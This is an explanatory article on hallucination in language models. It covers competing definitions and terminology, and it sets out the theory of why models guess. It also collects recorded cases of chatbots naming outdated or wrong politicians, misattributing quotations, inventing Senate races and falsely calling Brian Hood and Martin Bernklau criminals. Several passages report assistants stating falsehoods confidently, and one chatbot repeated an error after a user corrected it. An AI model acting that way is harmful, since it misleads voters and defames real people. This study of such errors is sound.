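# Hallucination in Language-Model Output: Wrong Officeholders and Other Factual Substitutions

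## What hallucination means for generated text

"The current Chancellor of Germany is Olaf Scholz" stopped being true on 6 May 2025, when Friedrich Merz took office. A language model that produces this sentence after that date has made a factual substitution, which is a wrong detail in place of a right one of the same kind, in an otherwise sensible statement. The grammar and tone are right, and only the person named is wrong. Models can make the same error with offices, parties, electoral districts and dates.

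People who build and study language models usually call such errors hallucinations. In a widespread current sense, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. The word also has stricter and looser senses, and under one of them the Scholz sentence is not a hallucination.

### How a model produces a name

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. After "The current Chancellor of Germany is", tokens that begin the names of German politicians get high probabilities and most others get almost none. This procedure does not look up who holds the office. The choice of token is also usually partly random, so the same question can produce different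 answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author. It gave three different dates, all wrong, although the prompt requested a date only if the model had the answer.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. That text carries no labels that mark statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out; the model gets only examples of fluent language. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance with human ratings of its answers, so that it responds usefully to questions and makes fewer false statements. (Kalai and colleagues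 argue that common scoring schemes, which give no credit for "I don't know", work against the second aim.)

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in 2024 has learned from many pages that describe Scholz as chancellor and none that describe Merz as chancellor. The usual remedy is web search, also called retrieval, in which a separate program fetches pages at the time of the question and adds their text to the model's input. The name in the answer may then come from the fetched pages or from what the model learned in training, and either can be wrong.

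### From unfaithful summaries to false statements

*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces the use of "hallucination" in computing to computer-vision research in 2000, where it was a positive term for software that made a blurred image more useful by adding plausible pixels. The word later came to mean a fault, such as an image caption that named objects not in the image, or a machine translation that read well but had little to do with the original. Because a translation system works from a source text, researchers could judge its output against that text without having to settle what was true in the world.

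Research on automatic summaries worked the same way and gave the field most of its vocabulary. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used 500 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist and four more by automatic systems. Three annotators judged each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary, marking every stretch of the summary that the article did not support. They found such stretches in more than 70% of the summaries. The systems are obsolete and the rate has no bearing on current models, but researchers still use the categories.

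The running example in that study is an article reporting that the Conservatives had chosen Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London. One system's summary called Sadiq Khan, his likely Labour rival, a former London mayor, though Khan had not yet held the office. Maynez and colleagues classed this as an *intrinsic* hallucination because the summary misuses material that is in the article. Another summary was about a "Nigel Goldsmith". This is an *extrinsic* hallucination because it adds a name that is not in the article. A third summary dated the election to 2016, which is correct but also extrinsic, since the article gives no year. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept correct additions like this where they improve a summary, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong.

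The "2016" case shows why the field needed a second pair of terms, faithfulness (agreement with the source) and factuality (agreement with the world). Suppose a user asks for a summary of a 2023 newspaper article that mentions "Chancellor Scholz". A summary that keeps the title is faithful, even if a reader who takes it as current news will be misinformed. A summary that silently changes the name to Merz is unfaithful, and it attributes to Merz things that Scholz did.

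For some years, researchers continued to judge hallucination against the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defined it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and noted that extrinsic errors in summaries had drawn little research because checking them takes knowledge of the world. Then people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), writers stretched "source" to cover reference databases and general knowledge, until many papers used "hallucination" to mean simply fluent text that is factually wrong.

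The meaning of "extrinsic" also changed. In the summarization studies, it meant "not in the article". Kalai and colleagues use it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, while others use it only for output that contradicts the training data. A figure for "extrinsic hallucinations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it is based on.

### Current definitions

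Kalai and colleagues give the simplest definition. They divide plausible strings of text into valid ones and errors, and call a plausible string a hallucination if it contains at least one falsehood. They leave out gibberish because the best current models rarely produce it. They also mention a common alternative definition, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They say their mathematical results cover both definitions because they assume the training data is entirely valid, and a false statement cannot be grounded in true ones. That assumption fails for officeholders even when nobody has made a mistake, because a true statement can become outdated. "Scholz is chancellor" was true when it was written, so a model can repeat it, fully grounded in its training data, and still be wrong.

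Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) defend a version of that alternative in *HalluLens*. They define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input, and treat errors about the world as a separate problem, factuality. In their example, a user asks a model with a September 2023 cutoff about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers with the Tokyo games of 2021. By the end of 2024 the right answer was Paris. They explicitly call this a factuality error, not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with everything in the model's training data. One argument for the separation is that a developer can check output against a fixed body of training text, whereas checking it against the world requires an outside authority, and the truth is sometimes disputed. Another is that the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when it lacks information prevents invented answers but adds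 no new facts, while correcting an outdated answer requires new information.

Liu and colleagues try to bring all the earlier senses under one scheme. Anyone who calls an output a hallucination, they argue, has already made some choices, usually without stating them:

- a reference world *W*, meaning whatever the evaluator treats as the truth, such as an article, a database or the present state of the world;
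- a view *V*, the part of that world which the model could see when it answered;
- a conflict policy *P*, which settles what prevails when sources disagree.

The reference, the view and the policy together determine a truth function *T*, which labels each claim *c* in an output as true, false or unknown. An output is a hallucination if *T* labels at least one of its claims false. In one of the paper's worked examples, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The reference is the official record, the view is empty because the model had no documents, and the policy ranks real-world facts above the model's memory. Jon Fosse won the prize, so the claim is false and the output is a hallucination.

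The scheme is mainly useful as a checklist, because anyone who uses it to report a rate must state what "true" meant. However, its formal test is broader than its stated scope. Liu and colleagues write that they mean only errors that come from an inaccurate internal picture of the world, and they treat separately cases in which training has rewarded a confident answer despite uncertainty. The test checks only the claims in the output, so a wrong name fails it regardless of the cause.

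Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means that the response does not explicitly express uncertainty. "I don't know" is therefore not a hallucination, and neither is a wrong answer that begins "I am not sure, but maybe". They give two reasons for this definition. Current models are fluent by default, so plausibility no longer distinguishes one response from another. A reader also has no reason to check a wrong answer stated without a warning, so it does more harm than a wrong answer that comes with one. Under this definition, a model that hedged every sentence would have a hallucination rate of zero even if it named the wrong minister every time. Kim and colleagues partly address this problem by asking researchers to report expressed uncertainty as a separate figure. They also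 divide hallucinations by whether some rewording of the question brings out the correct answer.

Researchers do not always use the word this strictly. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error regardless of how the model worded it, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Only 23% of the papers used one of the first two definitions and also treated hallucination as at least partly distinct from uncertainty.

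They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, before showing them the proposed definitions. All but one (95.8%) agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, and four (16.7%) reported having done so in their own work. Twenty-four people is a small sample. The audit also has no category for the training-data definition, so it lists *HalluLens* under "any factual error", a reading that Bang and colleagues reject. The general finding that the term has no agreed definition still holds, because others reached it by different methods. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) found no agreement on the term across 103 publications on language processing. Maleki and colleagues collected 333 definitions through fourteen databases and found no consistent one, and some of the characteristics contradicted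 each other.

### Four wrong names under each definition

The disagreement affects which answers count as hallucinations. Consider four answers to the question of who is Chancellor of Germany, all given after May 2025. The first is a stale answer, "Olaf Scholz". The second is an invented name, meaning one whose bearer never held the office: "Armin Laschet", who ran for chancellor in 2021 and lost. In the third, an assistant with web search repeats a page that wrongly lists Laschet as chancellor. The fourth is a hedged wrong name, "I'm not certain, but I think it is Olaf Scholz." The table shows whether each answer is a hallucination under the wording of each definition.

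| Is it a hallucination? | Kalai and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale name | Yes | Yes against today's facts; no against a reference from before May 2025 | Yes | No, a factuality error |
| Invented name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless some training text supports it |
| Name copied from a wrong page | Yes | Depends on whether fetched pages or real-world facts prevail | Yes | No, it agrees with the input |
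| Hedged wrong name | Unclear | Outside the scheme | No, expressed uncertainty | Depends on the training data |

The invented name is the only case that nearly all the definitions count as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues are a possible exception, since they do not count output that any part of the training data supports. If the training text included a satirical article about Chancellor Laschet, the name would not be a hallucination by their definition.

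The definitions disagree most about a name that was once correct but is now out of date. Kim and colleagues list a training cutoff among the causes of one kind of hallucination, so they would clearly count it. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also includes outdated facts, under the heading "temporal disorientation", although his example, a Nobel Prize for Murakami in 2016, was never true. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, a model that had perfectly learned its training data could name the previous government after every election without hallucinating. That definition is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know whether the model reproduces what it learned, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know who is in office now.

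Liu and colleagues recommend checking answers to open questions against a bounded, versioned reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. Under a snapshot from early 2025, "Scholz" would count as true. Any test of officeholders therefore has to state the date its answer key applies to, or the same answer can pass in one evaluation and fail in another.

When the model copies a wrong name from a retrieved page, retrieval has worked as intended and the error is in the page. Liu and colleagues give an example of question answering with retrieved documents in which the documents take precedence over the model's memory and the evaluator assumes they are correct. Under that policy the copied name is not a hallucination, but it would be one if the evaluator ranked the real world above the documents. Kalai and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, compare the answer with the truth, so where the name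 came from doesn't matter in their approach. An evaluator who checks only whether an assistant's answers match its cited pages will miss every error of this kind.

The least settled case is whether a wrong name counts as a hallucination when the model hedges it. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete, and they mention hedging among other ways to signal uncertainty. OpenAI describes hallucinations on the same page both as "plausible but false statements", which would include a hedged falsehood, and as answers that a model "confidently generates", which would exclude one. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true", one their scheme can't judge unless the model attaches a figure, such as 70%.

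Even the clear "no" from Kim and colleagues has a complication, because they apply their formal labels to a question rather than to each answer. If no version of the question elicits the right name and one version elicits "I don't know", they classify the whole question as expressed uncertainty, even if the model flatly answered "Scholz" to other versions.

### "Confabulation" and "fabrication"

Part of the dispute is about the word itself. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, but a language model doesn't perceive anything when it answers a question. Maleki and colleagues report a further objection from psychiatrists, that the metaphor adds to the stigma of schizophrenia by linking software errors to one of its symptoms. In *ChatGPT*, Emsley (2023), writing as editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, proposed "fabrications and falsifications" instead.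 Kim and colleagues report that 40.46% of researchers in a study by Venkit and colleagues preferred "fabrication".

The other candidate is "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that a patient produces to fill a gap in memory, without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that precise metaphors improve understanding and that "confabulation" fits better than "hallucination". Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, summarize the case for the term: it implies no sensory experience, is more considerate of people with mental illness, and signals the absence of malice.

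The replies are fairly strong. Maleki and colleagues observe that confabulation is also a mental health term, so switching to it only moves the stigma. Sui and colleagues themselves grant that both words are borrowed from psychiatry and liken software to a person. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) places the likeness in visible behaviour, filling gaps and keeping a story coherent, while the underlying mechanism is next-token prediction without any memory of lived events.

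The term "confabulation" also already has incompatible technical meanings, which is a bigger problem for anyone reading the research. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with the software's random choices. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows that usage. Kim and colleagues use it for nearly the opposite, answers that stay wrong however the question is worded. A model that gives "Scholz" every time, under every wording, confabulates only in Kim and colleagues' sense.

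"Fabrication" describes an invented name well, but not an outdated one, such as Olaf Scholz given as the current German chancellor, because he did hold the office. Liu and colleagues consider "hallucination" too entrenched to replace realistically, and Kim and colleagues keep it as the general term despite criticizing how researchers use it.

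## Kinds of wrong name in political text, with recorded cases

The wrong name in a political answer usually belongs to a real politician, such as a former minister, a candidate in another race or the representative of a neighboring district. Each of these errors is believable for a different reason, and readers need different knowledge to catch each one. Sometimes the answer names the right people but confuses their roles, for example by attributing a real quotation to the wrong speaker or describing the witness in a scandal as the culprit. Occasionally the person, the office or the whole election does not exist.

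Most of the well-documented cases come from two journalistic investigations. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots for the *Washington Post* before the US midterm elections of November 2026, using addresses in every county.

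Recorded cases show which kinds of error occur, but not how often. Both teams published examples that made a point clearly, and somebody had to notice each error before anyone could record it. Millions of people can correct a wrong name for the pope, but a wrong name for a county treasurer may get past every reader. The cases also come from the products available at the time, and the companies have since replaced the free versions that gave the 2025 answers.

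The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, sorts errors by the editorial standard they break, and one answer can break several. It puts a former minister named as the current one under "out-of-date information", a misattributed quotation in a separate chapter on quotations, and a misattributed opinion in a third chapter. Wrong names appear under all of these headings, so no single heading's total is a count of wrong names, whereas sorting errors by what replaced what keeps wrong names together.

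### A former holder named as the current one

The EBU study contains several stale answers. The German broadcaster DW, whose questions produced the Scholz and Stoltenberg answers, noted that Merz had been chancellor for a month by then. The two British cases below come from an earlier BBC study, which Tech.co's *Study* summarizes. The Syrian case comes from the German news site tuenews, whose article *AI often gives incorrect answers* (2025) does not name the chatbot.

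| Office | Assistant and date | Name given | Actual holder at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor of Germany | ChatGPT, May–June 2025 | Olaf Scholz | Friedrich Merz |
| Secretary General of NATO | ChatGPT, May–June 2025 | Jens Stoltenberg | Mark Rutte |
| Belgian justice minister | Gemini, May–June 2025 | Paul Van Tigchelt | Annelies Verlinden |
| Pope | ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, 28–30 May 2025 | Francis | Leo XIV |
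| UK prime minister | ChatGPT or Copilot (reports differ), December 2024 | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer |
| First Minister of Scotland | ChatGPT or Copilot (reports differ), December 2024 | Nicola Sturgeon | John Swinney |
| President of Syria | Unnamed chatbot, 2025 or earlier | Bashar al-Assad | Ahmed al-Sharaa, as head of the transitional government |

All of these answers were once correct, which makes the errors hard to spot. Scholz led the German government for more than three years, so a reader abroad who remembers his name has no reason to question it unless they know he has been replaced. Most people who follow the news knew in May 2025 that there was a new pope, but few outside Belgium would have known that there was a new Belgian justice minister. The Sturgeon answer was two officeholders out of date, since Humza Yousaf had held the post between her and Swinney.

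One of the papal answers contradicted itself. Asked in Dutch, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then added "He died on April 21, 2025", citing the same Wikipedia article for both statements. A careful reader could catch the error without knowing anything about Leo XIV. The error was harder to spot in the other two answers. ChatGPT, answering in Swedish, linked to a page from the Finnish broadcaster Yle that contained the correct information, according to the EBU's Toolkit, and to an irrelevant Wikipedia article about Yle itself. Gemini advised the user to look for articles about "Pope Francis" on the site of the Dutch broadcaster NOS.

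Election results go out of date in the same way. In June 2025 the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Copilot who had won the country's legislative elections, and Copilot gave the result of the 2024 elections, although Portugal had voted again in May. The same centre-right alliance came first both times, so an answer like this can name the correct winner while describing the previous parliament.

The harm is usually modest, as when someone writes to the wrong minister or blames an old government for a new one's decision. It is more serious when the chatbot contradicts a user who already knows the right answer. Oula Mahfouz, who works for tuenews, knew that al-Assad had fallen and pointed out the mistake, but the chatbot repeated it. It gave up-to-date information only when she explicitly asked for a correction. A user less sure of the facts might have accepted the mistake before reaching that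 point.

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about the raid. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." Perplexity's answer stated that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and attributed contrary claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The article concedes that Perplexity's statement about Maduro was technically accurate because it specified late 2025. Capture also doesn't by itself remove a president from office, so the clear error in both answers is denying the event. The article's concern is that users who had read accurate news might conclude they had been manipulated. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's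 assistant did not make the mistake.

### A person from another office or race

For an address in Wyoming, Claude's voter guide listed the US Senate race as Curt Meier, a Republican, against Ana Cordova, a Democrat, after the words "Here's what I can confirm." Schaul and Duncan found that neither was running for the Senate. Meier was seeking re-election as state treasurer, and Cordova was running for superintendent of public instruction, the official who oversees Wyoming's schools.

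Both people in this answer were candidates for statewide office in the right state and year. A voter who looks up either name will find a real campaign, which seems to confirm the answer. To see the error, the voter has to check which office each person is running for, preferably against the state's official list of candidates. The false pairing also leaves out the actual Senate candidates, and a voter who believes it may not expect to see Meier under treasurer or Cordova under superintendent.

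A prominent politician can also displace a less prominent one from the same party. *Don't bother asking AI about the EU elections* (May 2024), by the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, reported chatbots' answers about the parties' lead candidates for the European Parliament. Asked in Russian, Copilot gave wrong names, including Olaf Scholz for the Social Democrats. Scholz was then chancellor and the best-known member of his party, but he was not a candidate, and Katarina Barley led the party's list. Asked in German, Copilot correctly named Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann for the Free Democrats and said it had not found the other parties' lead candidates. Someone who reads political news mainly in Russian is probably also less likely to know who heads a German party's European list.

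An answer can also name the right person but the wrong office. The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked Perplexity how long Vladimir Putin had been president, and the answer was 25 years. For four of those years, from 2008 to 2012, he was prime minister. LRT's reviewer suspected that the error came from a source that gave 25 years as his total time in power, which is a fair description of how long he had ruled Russia. The difference matters for understanding how Putin stayed in power, because he became prime minister when the constitution barred him from a third consecutive term as president.

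### The politician of a neighbouring district

Each member of the US House of Representatives represents one district, so an answer that puts a voter in the wrong district also names the wrong politician. Given an address in Maryland's 4th District, Google's AI Mode (the chat interface of its search engine) placed the voter in the 5th. It then reported that Representative Steny Hoyer, a Democrat, was facing an unnamed Republican challenger.

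The guide gave the voter the wrong district and also listed Hoyer, who had announced his retirement in January. The candidates in the 5th District were Adrian Boafo, a Democrat, and Chris Chaffee, a Republican. Replacing Hoyer with those names would not have helped the voter, who could not vote in that district. Correcting the district would have removed Hoyer from the guide.

Hoyer is a believable answer because he was still in Congress, had represented the neighboring area for decades, and is one of Maryland's best-known politicians. Voters who know their district number would notice the error at once, but many don't know it, which is one reason to ask for a voter guide. A postal address gives little clue because district lines can cut through towns and postcodes. Voters who trust the answer spend time comparing people they cannot vote for, then find unfamiliar names on the ballot. Between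 elections, the same error leads people to send requests for help to an office that serves other constituents.

A chatbot may copy a mistake from a web page. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated a wrong congressional district from myvotega.com, which labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, told the *Post* that it was a small test site and that he was surprised ChatGPT had cited it. He then corrected the entry. Before the correction, a reader who checked the citation would have found that the page agreed with the chatbot. The page had assigned the whole county to the wrong district, so this one error could affect many voters.

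Chatbots made similar errors before the Welsh parliamentary election of 7 May 2026. Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*, describes a BBC Wales test that gave six chatbots the profiles of fictional voters. The answers included wrong constituencies and candidates who were not on the ballot. Wales was using new constituencies, so voters who relied on their memory of the previous election could also have been wrong, and would have had little basis for doubting the chatbot.

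### A real quotation with the wrong speaker

LRT also asked ChatGPT to explain the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. The answer quoted Volodymyr Zelensky as calling the deal "balanced and fair". The quote is real, but it came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, and the article ChatGPT cited attributed it to her.

The attribution to Zelensky is believable because the deal was his government's, and presidents commonly praise agreements their ministers negotiate. Searching for the phrase might not expose the error, since the results would confirm that a senior Ukrainian had used it. The reader has to open the article and check who is quoted. The error also gives the statement more weight by turning a minister's defence of a deal into a head of state's judgement, which another government or Zelensky's opponents at home could hold him to.

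AI assistants also wrongly attribute claims to news organizations. In an answer for the German broadcaster ZDF about the Los Angeles fires, Copilot credited ZDF's news service with an analysis showing that climate change had raised the risk. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini listed SVT among the critics who argue that he has undermined democratic institutions. SVT had taken no such position, and its reviewer called the answer "deeply troubling". These attributions look natural because broadcasters report on climate research and on Orbán, and readers can miss the difference between reporting a view and holding it. Public broadcasters are expected to be impartial, so an invented opinion about a foreign leader gives their critics apparent evidence of bias.

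An incomplete description of a speaker can mislead even when no name is wrong. In an answer about why Zelensky does not wear suits, Perplexity attributed a statement to a "commentator" without mentioning that this person was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. Readers needed to know about the relationship to judge the remark.

Some answers name the right speaker but get the words wrong. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". The Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada pointed out that he actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and that several news outlets had summarized this as a denunciation of a stupid trade war. Readers have to check an altered quotation against the original, just as they would a wrong name.

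### A wrong role in a real event

Brian Hood helped expose a bribery scandal at Securency, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, and later became mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. In early 2023 ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the criminals. Sands (2023), in *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?*, reported that in ChatGPT's version Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and corruption and gone to prison.

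According to The Wombat Post, a local newspaper, the false account had Hood bribing officials in Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam between 1999 and 2005, authorizing payments to a Malaysian arms dealer, and receiving 30 months in prison in 2012 after admitting two counts of false accounting. These details resemble a court record. The scandal was real and Hood was connected to it, so a quick search for the two together would seem to support the story. To spot the error, a reader would need to know or look up which side of the case he was on. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reported that Hood learned of the problem only when members of the public told him.

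Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal complaint on 21 March 2023, the first step towards what would have been the first defamation suit over ChatGPT's output. He later dropped the claim, and told The Courier that expense was a large factor, since the case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars (*Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*). Wilding (2024), a media law specialist, adds that it is difficult to sue a company in the United States and to prove that anyone beyond the first user had seen the statements. By the time Hood dropped the claim, a later version of ChatGPT no longer repeated them. Wilding thinks the publicity had also gone some way towards repairing Hood's reputation, though someone without a mayor's access to the press could not count on such coverage.

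Copilot made similar errors about Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who spent years reporting on criminal trials. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) recounts that when he entered his name and location in 2024, Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. These were the crimes and circumstances of defendants in trials he had covered. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* adds that Copilot also supplied his full address and telephone number, and a route to his home on request. Giving out his address while calling him a child abuser slanders him and puts him in physical danger.

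Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues in the Nieman Lab article that Bernklau's name had appeared so often beside descriptions of crimes that the model produced them together. Thorne infers this from how language models work and presumes that Bernklau's reports were in the training data. The explanation fits the case, but nobody outside Microsoft could verify it. It does show why a reader needs to check whether a name on a page is the reporter's byline or the defendant's.

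Bernklau had almost as much trouble as Hood in getting a remedy. The authorities rejected his criminal complaint because they could not identify a human author. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared for a few days and then returned. By late September 2024, Microsoft had added a prepared reply that explained the error and cleared him. The reply fixed only the answer about Bernklau. heise online points out that lawyers and judges are open to the same confusion because their work also causes their names to appear alongside crimes. Politicians who used to be prosecutors, or who have led an inquiry into someone else's corruption, face the same risk.

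### An invented person, office or race

A wrong name can belong to a real person, as when a model calls Armin Laschet chancellor. In other cases, the model names something that does not exist.

Robinson describes a book about John Swinney, the Scottish first minister, that was apparently AI-generated but not labelled as such. According to the book, he was a half-Polish teacher from Akron, Ohio, whose mother, Kazimiera, was a "Polish school dinner lady". Swinney comes from Edinburgh, his mother's name was Agnes, and he has never taught in a school, though he did serve as Scotland's education secretary, which may make the false career easier to believe. Few voters know the name of a politician's mother, and an odd, specific detail can look researched, so the story could mislead them about a candidate's origins and experience.

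Chatbots can also invent institutions and documents. Asked about Türkiye and the European Union, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". There is no such article and no official EU policy of that name. The title sounds plausible because the EU does have an enlargement policy and often sets targets by year. Sands reported that in 2023 a chatbot invented a sexual harassment story about a real law professor and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Inventions like these are easier to catch than a misplaced name, because a reader who follows the link or searches for the article will find nothing. Readers who accept the citation as sufficient evidence will still believe them.

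In two of the *Post*'s cases, the assistant listed a US Senate race in a state that had none in 2026. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri address included a Senate seat, and Amazon's Alexa listed Chuck Schumer's New York seat as up for election. Senators serve six-year terms, and each state's two seats come up in different years, so about a third of the states have no Senate contest in a regular election. Schumer had won his current term in 2022, so his next election was due in 2028.

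A voter who knows the cycle can work this out, but most people have no reason to remember it. The mistake is easy to believe because the midterms filled the news with Senate races elsewhere, and a vacancy can bring a special election in an off year. People who believe it may look for candidates who do not exist, or conclude at the polling station that their ballot is missing a contest. Those who already distrust election officials may take the missing contest as evidence of wrongdoing. Amazon told the *Post* that it had found the cause of the errors, and it paused Alexa's voter guides.

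## Why a model supplies a name it does not know

In most of these cases the assistant could have answered "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give the most detailed account of why models so often supply a name instead. They use a theorem to argue that pretraining would lead a model to make false statements even if all its training text were true. They also argue, using simple arithmetic about test scores, that post-training leaves many of these errors in place because the usual tests reward guessing.

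### Writing true statements and recognizing them

The theorem connects writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, a task the paper calls "Is-It-Valid". A model that wrote only valid statements could also serve as a judge, since it would give valid statements higher probabilities than invalid ones. So a model will write errors where its probabilities do not separate the two.

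To make this exact, take a finite set of plausible strings, such as every sentence that names some person as mayor of some town. Call the valid strings V and the errors E, and assume, as before, that the training text contains no errors. After pretraining, the model gives each string a probability, and a simple rule turns it into a judge: a string passes as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Half of the strings in the judge's test come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random. The theorem is then:

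**err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ**

- err is the probability that a string the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the judge gets wrong. It is about one half when the model has no information at all.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the strings above the cut-off and the share of the training distribution that those strings make up.

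The factor of two arises because each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the judge wrongly passes an error, the model must have given that string a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The judge can also wrongly reject valid strings. A well-calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training distribution does. Valid strings below the cut-off can account for only a little of that, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must go to errors.

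The argument therefore depends on δ being small. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and a small δ is a weak version of the same requirement. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the strings above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor would improve its predictions, and pretraining searches for such improvements.

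The theorem allows for a system that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", but it predicts ordinary text poorly. The bound applies to base models (models straight out of pretraining), and only so far as they are calibrated.

### Facts that appear only once

Getting a number from the theorem requires knowing how often the judge fails. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already found a way to estimate the hallucination rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule connects to anything else in the training text. Sums are not arbitrary in this sense, because a model can learn arithmetic.

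Kalai and Vempala estimate the hallucination rate with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose one in ten training statements is about a mayor mentioned nowhere else in the training data. Then the chance that the next statement is about a new mayor is also about one in ten. A calibrated model must assign roughly that much probability to statements about unfamiliar mayors, and since it has no information about their names, nearly everything it writes about them is false. The hallucination rate should therefore be at least the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, minus some correction terms. Kalai and Vempala proved this for text generated without a prompt, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know".

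Kalai and colleagues give an informal version of the rule for birthdays, in which a model errs on at least 20% of them if 20% appear exactly once in the training data. For a corpus that covers 1,000 local mayors and names 200 of them exactly once, this version suggests an error rate of at least 20%. The formal definition gives a lower rate because it divides by the number of training statements, not the number of mayors. If each of the other 800 mayors appears ten times, there are 8,200 statements and the rate is 200/8,200, or 2.4%. If each appears only twice, the rate is 200/1,800, or 11%.

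The 200 mayors are used to estimate how often a question will concern another mayor, one whom the corpus never names. The model may have memorized all 200, so it need not get any of them wrong. The theorem's error rate also assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text, where famous mayors dominate. Someone who asked about every town in a country equally often could see far more errors.

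The theorem guarantees nothing for a corpus this small. One of its correction terms is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of statements. This term is about 98 percentage points for 8,200 statements and is still about 4 points for ten million. The example illustrates the rule but is not a prediction of the error rate for any real set of mayors.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship experimentally. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often records repeated, and as the share of facts appearing only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also fine-tuned transformer models on invented biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples,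 which deliberately makes a model overconfident about them, cut hallucinations by up to 40%. The direction of these results agrees with the theory, including its prediction that worse calibration can mean fewer false statements. The size of the effect varied too much between models for the researchers to offer a formula.

### Officeholders compared with birthdays

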